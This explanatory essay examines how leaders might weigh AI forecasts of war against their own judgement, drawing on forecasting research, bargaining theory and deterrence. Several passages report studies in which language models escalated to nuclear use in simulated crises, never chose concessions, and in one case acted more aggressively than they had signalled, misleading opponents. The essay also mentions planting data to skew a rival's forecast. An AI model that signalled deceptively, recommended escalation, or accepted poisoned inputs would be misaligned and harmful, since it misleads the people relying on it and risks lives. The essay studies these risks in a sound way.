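Leaders have not overridden enough AI forecasts of war for anyone to judge the results, so the evidence comes from other fields. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts often did about as well as the formulas but did substantially better in only a small minority of the studies.

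Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied a situation closer to the leader's, in which people see a computer's forecast and then change it. They collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because staff usually had a definite reason for them, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the staff were too optimistic.

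Moving a forecast of victory from 20% to 70% is a large adjustment, which suggests that the leader may know something, but it is also an upward one, which suggests wishful thinking. Sales staff find out within weeks whether their adjustments were right. A government could give its leaders similar feedback by recording when they disagree with the system on smaller questions, such as whether a ceasefire will last until Friday, and scoring both forecasts. After a hundred such disagreements, a leader who claims to know better than the system would have some evidence, though not from predicting the outcome of a war.

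### Replacing a judgement or weighing it

Even if the system deserves trust, philosophers disagree about whether the leader should still weigh their own reasons. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's directives should replace a person's own reasons on the matter. Roughly, this holds when people who follow the authority act better on the reasons that apply to them than they would by deciding for themselves. Linda Zagzebski extended this view to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons if adopting it is more likely to lead that person to the truth than working the question out alone.

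A simple calculation shows the appeal of deferring to the system. Suppose the system correctly predicts whether an attack will succeed 80% of the time, the leader does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 44% of cases, and the system will be right in 73% of those. A leader who always adopts the system's prediction will be right 80% of the time. A leader who overrules it in half of the disagreements, with no skill at choosing which half, will be right 70% of the time.

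Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. Suppose the 20% forecast depends on a typing error that gave the leader's army 5,000 troops instead of 50,000. The leader knows the army's size, but can catch the mistake only if that knowledge still counts. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose judgement can be very strong evidence but is still weighed with everything else a person knows.

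Zagzebski could reply that the leader may still use what they know to decide whether the system is reliable. But the size of the army matters both to the system's reliability and to who will win, and it's hard to see how a leader could consider it for one purpose and ignore it for the other. Lackey's view is therefore better for forecasts. The calculation still shows the danger of weighing the evidence badly. A leader can limit that danger by fixing the system's weight in advance and changing it only for a specific error or a documented private fact.

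### Averaging the two forecasts

The plain average of 45% is one way to combine the two forecasts, but forecasters often average log-odds instead, because percentage points don't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Going from 1% to 2% doubles a chance, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. The log-odds of a probability p are:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, the leader's 70% has log-odds of 0.85, and the machine's 20% has log-odds of −1.39. If w is the weight on the machine, the combined figure is:

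L = (1 − w) × 0.85 + w × (−1.39)

Equal weights give −0.27, which converts back to a 43% chance of victory. A weight of 0.8 on the machine gives 28%. The combined estimate falls below 50% once the machine's weight exceeds about 0.38, so a leader who trusts the machine somewhat less than themselves should still take the settlement worth 30. Other settlements require different weights:

| Value of settlement | Chance of victory needed | Leader should settle if the machine's weight is above |
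|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 30 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 15 | 35% | 0.66 |
| −10 | 10% | No weight is enough |

The choice of averaging method matters little here, since a plain average crosses 50% at a weight of 0.40. It matters more when one forecast is extreme. The plain average of 50% and 1% is about 25%, but the log-odds average is 9%. Before averaging log-odds, a ministry should therefore check that events its system rates at 1% happen about 1% of the time.

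If neither forecaster is biased and their errors are independent, the best weights depend on the size of their typical errors. A leader could then justify giving the machine a weight below 0.38 only if its typical error, measured in log-odds, were more than about 28% larger than the leader's. But the leader is probably biased. If correcting for overconfidence reduces the leader's 70% to 55%, a weight of only 0.13 on the machine is enough to favour the settlement.

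Averaging can mislead when the leader and the machine have different evidence. Suppose both start from the record of attacking states since 1945, which won about one war in three. The leader's secret information raises the leader's estimate to 70%, and the machine's separate analysis of supply lines lowers its estimate to 20%. If both estimates correctly reflect their evidence and the two sets of evidence are independent, combining them gives a 54% chance of victory, and the leader should attack. But if the leader's information supports only 55%, the combined chance is 38%.

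The leader therefore needs to know what evidence each estimate is based on, which is easier if the ministry's analysts make their own forecast before seeing the machine's. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that intelligence agencies use forecasting to complement their established methods, such as scenario planning, rather than to replace them. If an agency stopped doing its own analysis to save money, the leader would have no analysts' estimate to average with the machine's.

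### Too much trust and too little

People may trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject its output even when they have good evidence that it is more reliable than they are (algorithm aversion). Both biases have contributed to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile crews, who usually relied on automated settings, helped cause three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down with 290 people on board.

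Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. The volunteers had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a suggestion, right or wrong, that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A minister who has used chatbots for a year without learning how they fail may therefore be more likely to follow AI advice than a complete novice or an expert would be.

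Confidence also affected how often volunteers changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice did so 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. The difference was reasonable, because practice had measured their skill at the task. But a leader's confidence may come from winning elections, which is not evidence of skill at forecasting wars.

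Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison covered the easier rounds with AI advice, where the volunteers could check the answer against a guide.

| Outcome, as a share of all these rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
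| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow bad advice, but no more likely to follow good advice. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets had an 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. They suggest that military training may explain the gap, but they can't prove it. They also say that people who kept their first answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI. A leader given a forecast of defeat has no guide to check it against and has far more to lose by accepting it.

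People may also judge machines too harshly for their mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a human. A leader might stop trusting the ministry's system if an attack succeeds after the system put its chance at 20%, although one in five such attacks should succeed. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. A cabinet could let the leader move the forecast by up to ten percentage points without giving a reason, and require a documented fact for any larger change. In the example, the leader could then raise the 20% to 30%, which would still favour the settlement.

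### Forecasts and recommendations

The arguments for deferring to a forecast don't automatically apply to a recommendation. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay describe AI as a prediction technology and distinguish prediction from judgement, which includes deciding what matters and how much. They argue that easier prediction makes human judgement more valuable, because someone still has to decide what to do with the predictions. AI should be most useful where data are good and people agree on what they want, but decisions about war usually meet neither condition.

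Suppose the ministry's system recommends accepting the settlement even though it forecasts a 60% chance of victory. It puts the losses from fighting at 40, so attacking is worth 20 and settling is worth 30. The leader would put those losses at 20, which makes attacking worth 40, so the same forecast supports the attack. But the leader may mistake the recommendation for a forecast of defeat. The system's valuation of soldiers' lives may be better than the leader's, but a good Brier score is no evidence of that.

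In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) measured what influences a model's advice on starting a war. Chupilkin gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, five imagined crises and asked it to score the case for invading from 0 to 100. The experiment varied seven facts, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths, and ran each of the 640 combinations 100 times. Raising the chance of victory from 30% or less to 70% or more added about 23 points to the score. Raising domestic support for the war from 25% to 65% added about 26. International condemnation lowered the score by almost 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the drawbacks.

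The leader's 70% and the machine's 20% fall on opposite sides of Chupilkin's comparison, so replacing one with the other would have changed this model's advice slightly less than a swing in public opinion would. A leader might think that popularity should count for much less, or civilian deaths for much more, but couldn't tell from the score alone how the model had weighed them. The advice also depended on the model, with average scores ranging from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures don't describe current systems, but a ministry could run the same experiment on the systems it uses.

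Newer models also give different answers from one another, and the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 scenarios about escalation by a nuclear-armed state. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and all five answers were the same for only 43% of the prompts. Jensen and colleagues also report that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

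A leader who asks once and follows the answer may therefore be deferring to chance. Running the system many times would show how much its advice varies, and the ministry should repeat its forecasts in the same way. If the 20% is the average of runs between 15% and 25%, the leader can treat it as the system's estimate. If the runs range from 5% to 60%, the spread needs to be explained before the leader treats the average that way.

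Telling a model whose values to apply may not solve the problem. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a war game about a US-China crisis. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the possible actions but were more likely to escalate in the first move. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. Current models follow instructions much better, but a ministry should still check that changing the stated values changes the advice.

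### Models that never surrendered

The most alarming evidence about machine recommendations comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn the models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, including a symbolic one, and no model ever chose any of them. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets near the fighting, appeared in 95% of the games.

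Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. A player won by gaining territory at the other's expense, and the side that acted more aggressively on each turn generally gained ground. According to the instructions, backing down would drive away allies, or losing would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Any lives a concession might save didn't count towards winning. A human player trying to win under these rules would have had little reason to concede either.

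*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could propose any action instead of choosing from a list, so they can't be certain why their results differ from Payne's. But a leader who asks a system how to win the province should expect more aggressive advice than one who asks what the country should do.

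The models also behaved differently when they faced a deadline. In Payne's games without a fixed deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and 21 games are too few to show whether the deadline caused the change. Still, the leader in the example has a deadline in May, so the ministry should also ask the system the question without the date and check whether its advice changes.

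Payne's games also show why a good forecasting record doesn't justify trusting a system's recommendations. The models had to predict their opponent's next move before choosing their own. Claude Sonnet 4 made the most accurate predictions, but it also used tactical nuclear weapons in the largest share of its games, 86%. A leader could reasonably have trusted its predictions of the enemy's moves while rejecting its advice on how to respond.

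When the forecast is kept separate, the leader is still responsible for the values and can change them if the forecast is unwelcome. After seeing the 20% forecast, the leader might suddenly decide that the province is worth 300 rather than 100. Writing down the values before seeing the forecast would make this harder. In the example, raising the province's value wouldn't justify an attack anyway. The settlement gives the leader part of the province, so the value of settling should also rise, from 30 to 90, while attacking would be worth only 40. At a 20% chance of victory, the case for settling gets stronger as the leader values the province more.

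## Whether shared forecasts would stop wars from starting

If the neighbour also saw the 20% forecast and believed it, the two governments might settle without fighting, because a war would destroy part of what they both want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so some settlement should leave both better off, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it.

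### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting earns each player $30 on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The settlements that both sides prefer to war make up the bargaining range.

Suppose the province is also worth 100 to the neighbour, each side would lose 20 by fighting, and the winner would take the whole province. The leader estimates a 70% chance of winning, which makes war worth 50, so the leader demands at least that much. The neighbour believes it has an 80% chance of winning, so it demands at least 60. The demands add up to 110, but the province is worth only 100.

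Researchers call this mutual optimism because the two sides' estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100%, in this case 150%. The table shows what happens as the estimates change.

| Leader's estimate of own chance | Neighbour's estimate of own chance | Least the leader would accept | Most the neighbour would give | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 50 | 40 | None |
| 55% | 80% | 35 | 40 | 35 to 40 |
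| 20% | 80% | 0 | 40 | 0 to 40 |
| 70% | 30% | 50 | 90 | 50 to 90 |

If both sides accept the machine's 20% estimate, any settlement that gives the leader between 0 and 40 is better for both than war, and the neighbour's offer of 30 is in that range. But they don't have to agree completely. The two sides would lose 40 between them by fighting, so a range remains until their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140%. Lowering the leader's estimate to 55% would be enough to create one. If each side would lose only 5 by fighting, the limit would be 110%, so the smaller the losses both sides expect, the more of their disagreement a shared forecast has to remove.

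If both sides accept the same forecast of how a war would end, there is a range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting, even if the forecast is wrong. But an inaccurate forecast shifts those settlements in favor of the side whose strength it overstates. If Ukraine's government had accepted the experts' forecast of a quick Russian victory in 2022, the two countries might have avoided a war, but on terms that reflected a military superiority Russia turned out not to have.

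### Can rational governments disagree about who will win?

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might disagree about their chances in a war. Emotion may distort their judgement, analysts may reach different conclusions from the same complicated facts, or each side may know something that the other doesn't. A shared forecast could help with the first two. Under a strict definition of rationality, however, only private information can make two rational governments disagree.

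Even private information has a limited effect if each side pays attention to the other's confidence. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". Their estimates must be equal if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. A leader who learns that the neighbour is 80% confident of winning should therefore ask what the neighbour knows.

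In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) use similar reasoning to argue that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states. They illustrate it with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Alice might want to play with a 4. But Bob would refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has at least a 4 and the best Alice can do is tie. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should he. Anyone who still agrees must have a 5 or a 6, so a player with a 5 can at best tie and should refuse too. Two players with sixes would tie and lose their fees, so nobody ever plays. Similarly, an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that one's own chances are worse than they seemed. Fey and Ramsay find that the result holds even for leaders who sometimes ignore information.

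Their proof assumes that war happens only if both sides consent, since either can choose a settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this lets a government impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. If the neighbour could prevent an attack by reopening talks, it would never have to give up any of the province.

In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, the state that is satisfied with the status quo makes a final offer without knowing how strong its opponent is. Suppose the leader may have secret artillery that gives a 70% chance of victory, compared with 20% without it. An offer of 50 would prevent war in either case. An offer of nothing would be just enough for a leader without the artillery, for whom war is worth 0, but a leader who has it would attack. The neighbour does better by offering nothing if it puts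 the chance that the artillery exists below:

k = (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.56

War follows only when the neighbour is confident and the leader really is strong, so both are optimistic. The neighbour learns of its mistake when the leader rejects its offer, and would then like to offer more. Fey and Ramsay conclude that the optimism is gone by the eve of war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if the leader's army could have three or more levels of strength, a rejection wouldn't reveal which, and the neighbour could stay too optimistic.

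Slantchev and Tarar have the better argument about real crises, because a government can start a war without its opponent's consent. Fey and Ramsay later dropped the assumption that war requires both sides' consent. Their *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016) concludes that mutual optimism is at best a partial explanation for war. Their *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) shows that when either side can attack, the possibility that one side is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war.

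War is possible in their model even when both sides are pessimistic. In one example, each country has a one in three chance of having a secret weakness, which gives an opponent without that weakness a 65% chance of victory. All other matches are even. A country without the weakness puts its chance of winning at 55%, so if it would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting, it would rather keep the half it has. But if each country expects any opponent without the weakness to attack, it will read restraint as a sign of weakness and attack to exploit it. War then breaks out in eight out of nine cases. The same example has a peaceful outcome too, in which neither country reads restraint that way. Both governments could therefore know the correct average odds and still fight because of what each expected the other to do.

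A single probability of victory may also miss what the two sides disagree about. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) models wars between unequal states and applies the model to the Pacific War. In the model, the stronger side hopes that its enemy will collapse in the first battle, while the weaker side hopes to survive that battle and get better terms once its enemy tires of fighting. Governments in such a dispute would need separate forecasts of whether the weaker army will survive the first months and what terms the stronger side will offer if that army survives.

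### Why governments would hide things from a shared machine

Two defence ministries could buy the same forecasting system and still get different forecasts, because each would enter its own secrets. The leader's ministry knows that the commander of the garrison has offered to change sides, but the neighbour may know that the offer is a trap. If both gave all their information to a neutral system, it could produce a single forecast, and the two governments could use that forecast to reach a settlement.

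The two governments would also have good reasons to lie to the AI. If they always settle in the middle of the bargaining range, the leader gets 20 points of the province when the agreed forecast gives a 20% chance of winning, and 30 when it gives 30%, so each government gains by making its army look stronger. Each also knows that the other has this motive, which makes even honest statements hard to believe. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. But Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

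An army may also need to hide its real strength. Fearon describes the start of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, which Tojo later cited as proof that forecasts of defeat could be wrong. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Telling the Russians this might have won concessions, but they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining Japan's plan for winning would have made it less likely to work.

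A forecast could give away a secret in the same way. If the commander's offer raises the leader's chance from 20% to 33%, and the neighbour sees the new number, the neighbour will look for the cause. It might replace the commander, and the leader would lose the advantage before the two sides could bargain over it.

Better forecasting could even encourage secrecy. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and choose how much to spend on their armies before they bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If a machine could estimate an army's strength from its published budget, a government could respond by publishing less or spending less predictably.

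AI systems that help manage a crisis may add to the deception. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, when the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had signalled. At intermediate levels of escalation, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time, so an opponent who had learned to trust its early signals would have been misled.

Even if both sides honestly disclosed every military fact, neither would know for certain how much the other was willing to suffer. Suppose both governments accept the 20% forecast, but the neighbour doesn't know whether the leader counts the cost of war as 20 or only 5. A leader who counts it as 20 would settle even if offered nothing, while one who counts it as 5 would demand at least 15. Offering 15 guarantees peace and leaves the neighbour with 85. Offering nothing leaves it with 100 if the leader accepts and 60 if the leader fights.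 If the neighbour thinks the chance of facing a leader who would demand 15 is below 37.5%, it will offer nothing and risk a war, even though both sides agree on each side's chance of winning.

### Spy satellites as a precedent

Satellites have already given governments much better information about each other's armed forces. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American satellites later helped show that he had very few. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites gave both superpowers an unprecedented amount of information about each other and ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War.

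In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) tested whether such knowledge is associated with peace by counting high-casualty military disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Pairs in which either state had reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to have such a dispute, especially when both had them.

Early and Gartzke explained why in an article for the Lowy Institute. A government that learns from a human spy about a gap in an enemy's defences will be tempted to exploit it in an attack, because the enemy would close the gap if it knew it had been found. Satellites, by contrast, keep working even though everyone knows they are watching. They make surprise harder and show both sides advantages that are difficult to undo, so the weaker side tends to make concessions instead of fighting. If this is right, a forecast that both governments can see should do more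 for peace than an equally good one that only one of them has.

The evidence doesn't prove that satellites caused the peace. The researchers adjusted for national power, distance, alliances and rivalries, but the first countries to have spy satellites were mostly nuclear powers, which have another strong reason to avoid large wars with each other. Satellites did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Early and Gartzke wrote for 360info that Vladimir Putin did not try to hide the possibility of an invasion and used the visible build-up to press demands on NATO. Many observers thought he was bluffing. The photographs showed where the tanks were, but not whether he would use them or how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

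A forecast is also harder to check than a photograph. Both governments can count the tanks in a photograph, but a government that receives a 20% forecast from its rival can't tell whether it comes from good evidence or from a ministry that wants better terms. Governments that hope to reduce the risk of war might therefore gain more by sharing the evidence, for example through inspections, and letting each side run its own forecast.

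### When only one side has the better forecaster

One good forecaster can prevent a war if the mistaken side has it. In the original example, the neighbour already puts the leader's chance of winning at 20%. If only the leader consults the forecaster and believes it, the leader accepts the offer of 30 and they avoid war.

The result is different if the neighbour is overconfident instead. Suppose the leader's machine correctly forecasts a 50% chance of winning, while the neighbour still thinks its own chance is 80%. The leader now needs at least 30 and the neighbour will concede at most 40, so they can settle, but the leader gets less than the even split that a true 50% chance would suggest. If the machine correctly forecasts 65%, the leader needs at least 45 and no deal is possible. The leader's best hope is to convince the neighbour that the forecast is right, but the neighbour has good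 reason to suspect a bluff.

A better forecaster can also cause a war that would not have happened if the countries had known less. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, each of two countries has poison gas, only gas masks, or neither. Each possibility is equally likely, and each country knows only what it has itself. Gas gives a 90% chance of victory against a country with neither, but only 30% against one with masks. All other matches are even. Peace gives each country half of what is in dispute, while war makes each lose, say, 5, whoever wins.

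A country with masks has a 57% chance of winning on average, so attacking looks slightly better than peace. But it expects an opponent with gas to attack anyway, so its own choice matters only if the opponent has no gas. In that case its chance is 50%, so it stays at peace. This changes if the opponent has a perfect forecaster and the country with masks knows it. An opponent with gas would then learn about the masks and hold back, so restraint would no longer show that the opponent has no gas. The country with masks would return to its estimate of 57% and attack. If both countries have masks, the forecaster therefore leads to a war that would not have happened without it.

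The better-informed side can also suffer because its enemy knows that it is informed. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example with a defender and an attacker. The defender must guess which of two situations it is in or decline to guess, and a wrong guess is disastrous. The attacker chooses between two moves. Without help, the defender declines to guess, and the attacker's best response leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. If the attacker knows that an AI will privately tell the defender which situation it is in, the attacker switches to the other move, and the defender guesses correctly but gets only 2. The defender would do better if the AI stayed silent, but the attacker has no reason to believe that the AI would.

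In practice, the neighbour may not know whether the leader has a good forecaster. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models this situation. One state makes an offer, and the other can first make an effort to learn its own strength in secret. If learning is very hard, the second state doesn't try, and there is no war. If learning is easy, the second state always does it, and the first bargains on that assumption. The risk of war is highest when learning is moderately hard, because the first state can't tell whether its opponent has learned. It sometimes makes a low offer that a leader who knew the army was weak would accept, but a leader who hasn't checked will reject the offer and fight.

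This model has only one round of bargaining, so it can't predict when the danger would be greatest in real disputes. But it suggests that the spread of forecasting systems could make war more likely at first and less likely later, and that announcing which systems a government uses could be safer than leaving its rivals to guess.

### Wars that perfect forecasts would not prevent

Two governments may still fight over something they can't divide, even if they have the same perfect forecaster, believe it, and know how much each of them would suffer. If the province's value lies in a single shrine that neither side will share, the leader can get only 0 or 100. At a 20% chance of victory, war is worth 0 to the leader, and the neighbour will never hand the shrine over.

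Fearon doubts that many disputes are really indivisible, because governments can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. They could also draw lots. A lottery that gave the leader a 20% chance of the shrine would be worth 20 to the leader and 80 to the neighbour, and each would gain 20 compared with war. The governments could use the forecast to set the odds. But the loser would have to hand over the shrine peacefully, even though its army was still intact.

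That is a commitment problem, which arises when a side can't guarantee that it will keep a deal once its power or incentives change. Suppose both sides agree that the leader has a 20% chance of winning this year but will have a 70% chance next year, when new aircraft arrive. War next year would be worth 50 to the leader and 10 to the neighbour, so the neighbour could expect to keep between 10 and 50 of the province in any settlement made then. Fighting this year is worth 60 to the neighbour, so it will attack now, even if the leader demands nothing this year, unless holding the province for one more year is worth more than 10.

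Both would prefer a permanent deal that left the neighbour with 70. The leader could sincerely promise one, but nobody could stop a later government with better aircraft from demanding more. Fearon notes that in such cases the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. An accurate forecast would make this worse if the neighbour learned next year's odds from it.

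Knowing about a rival's plans earlier can help, though. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that when a state's decision to arm is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters it from arming and peace prevails. The leader would have a good reason not to order the aircraft if the neighbour could see the order immediately. Placing the order is more tempting if the leader thinks it will stay secret, and the neighbour may then attack on suspicion alone.

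The advantage of striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose the leader has a 50% chance of winning by attacking first, but only a 5% chance if the neighbour attacks first. To refrain from attacking, the leader needs a settlement worth at least 30, and the neighbour needs one worth at least 75. The two sides' chances of winning by striking first add up to 145%, but neither side is overconfident, because each forecast assumes a different side attacks first. No settlement is stable when the gap between the leader's two chances (here 45 percentage points) is larger than the combined cost of war (here 40). Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large, since even the leaders of 1914 didn't reason this way, but a smaller advantage still narrows the bargaining range and leaves less room for other mistakes.

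Finally, some leaders would still go to war to stay in office. A dictator might even gain support at home by losing a war, and arms makers and nationalist parties may want one whatever the chance of winning. A public forecast could make it harder to win public support for such a war if citizens saw and trusted the forecast, but they may do neither where a dictator controls the press.

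## Deterrence when a state is known to follow its forecasts

Deterrence depends on the attacker expecting that an attack would not be worthwhile, and that expectation may differ from how the defence would perform. In the example, the neighbour's garrison is equally strong whether the leader believes the machine's forecast of a 20% chance of winning or believes the chance is 70%. But at 20% the leader accepts the settlement, so the forecast protects the province without any new troops. It would do so even if it were mistaken, as long as the leader believed it.

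### War games about Taiwan

Defenders therefore have a reason to publish forecasts that would discourage an attacker. The best-known examples concern Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. *The First Battle of the Next War*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 24 runs of a simulated Chinese invasion. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but American and allied forces lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. China also lost heavily. In 2025 CSIS ran 26 games about a blockade. *Lights Out?*, the resulting report, concludes that a blockade could cause Taiwan serious hardship but would not be a low-risk option for Beijing, because it could grow into a large war. It recommends strengthening deterrence by demonstrating that a blockade would not work.

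Other games came out differently from those in these two reports, which alone might discourage a Chinese planner. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024) compares games held between 2016 and 2023, whose results ranged from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese failure. American and Taiwanese chances got worse over the period. The US military keeps the results of its own games secret to avoid revealing weaknesses, according to The Washington Times (2023), although analysts and organisers have said that China often wins them. A rival that knows a government hides its bad results can treat silence as a bad result and will discount the good ones.

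There is little evidence that the published games have deterred anyone. CSIS's *Deterring a Cross-Strait Conflict*, a collection of Chinese writings on American strategy, finds no sign in the most recent articles that American efforts are dissuading China from increasing its pressure on Taiwan or preparing for military action. But Chinese authors have reasons to stress their country's resolve, so they might write similar things even if its leaders were privately worried.

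The absence of an invasion doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the games cut the yearly chance of an invasion from 5% to 2%. Four years of peace would then have a 92% chance with the games and an 81% chance without them, so four peaceful years would be only weak evidence that the games had helped. China may also not have been planning an attack. Many observers treat 2027, when China's military is supposed to have completed certain preparations, as a possible date for an invasion. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Chinese leaders routinely order preparations for a conflict over Taiwan, and that no evidence links the date to Xi Jinping's personal ambitions.

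In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns against reusing combat games to study deterrence, which requires different information. An invasion game usually starts after China has decided to invade, so it can't show what would have changed that decision. In a better test, players representing Chinese leaders would decide whether to invade at all, and only half of them would see the forecast of defeat. Even then, the test would measure the forecast's effect on the players, who might be easier to discourage than the real leaders.

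### How an enemy can exploit deference

A neighbour that knows the leader will act on the 20% forecast knows how little it needs to offer. At 20%, attacking is worth 0 to the leader's country, so any settlement worth more than 0 is better than war. The neighbour can cut its offer from 30 to 1, and the leader should still accept. Even if the forecast is perfectly accurate, the country gets 29 less than it would have if the neighbour had been unsure what the leader believed.

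A leader known to be more optimistic would get better terms, up to a point. The neighbour puts its own chance of winning at 80%, so it will give up at most 40 to avoid a war.

| Chance of victory the leader is known to act on | Least the leader would accept | Neighbour's best offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | Just above 0 | Peace |
| 35% | 15 | Just above 15 | Peace |
| 50% | 30 | Just above 30 | Peace |
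| 70% | 50 | None the leader would accept | War |

Optimism improves the settlement until the leader's estimate reaches 60%, and beyond that it causes a war. The leader can't safely aim for just below that limit without knowing what the neighbour believes. If the neighbour privately thought it had a 95% chance of winning, it would give up at most 25, and a leader who insisted on 30 would have to fight.

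Partial deference also lets the neighbour work out the least the leader will accept. If the neighbour knows that the leader starts from 70% and gives the machine equal weight when averaging log-odds, it can calculate that the leader will act on about 43% and accept 23. With a weight of 0.8 on the machine, the leader would act on 28% and accept 8. The neighbour may be able to learn the machine's forecast without a spy, by buying the same commercial model and entering its own information about both armies. It could also try to lower the forecast by planting data.

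Private optimism can protect the leader, but only if the neighbour thinks it likely enough. Suppose the neighbour doesn't know whether the leader follows the machine or trusts an estimate of 50%. As with the secret artillery, the neighbour can make an offer that satisfies both kinds of leader, here 30, and keep 70. Or it can offer almost nothing, which leaves it with nearly 100 if the leader accepts and 60 if the leader fights. The low offer is better for the neighbour unless it thinks the leader is at least 75% likely to be optimistic. If it puts that chance at 50%, it would make the low offer and accept an even chance of war. A moderate reputation for stubbornness could therefore lead to war without getting the leader a better offer.

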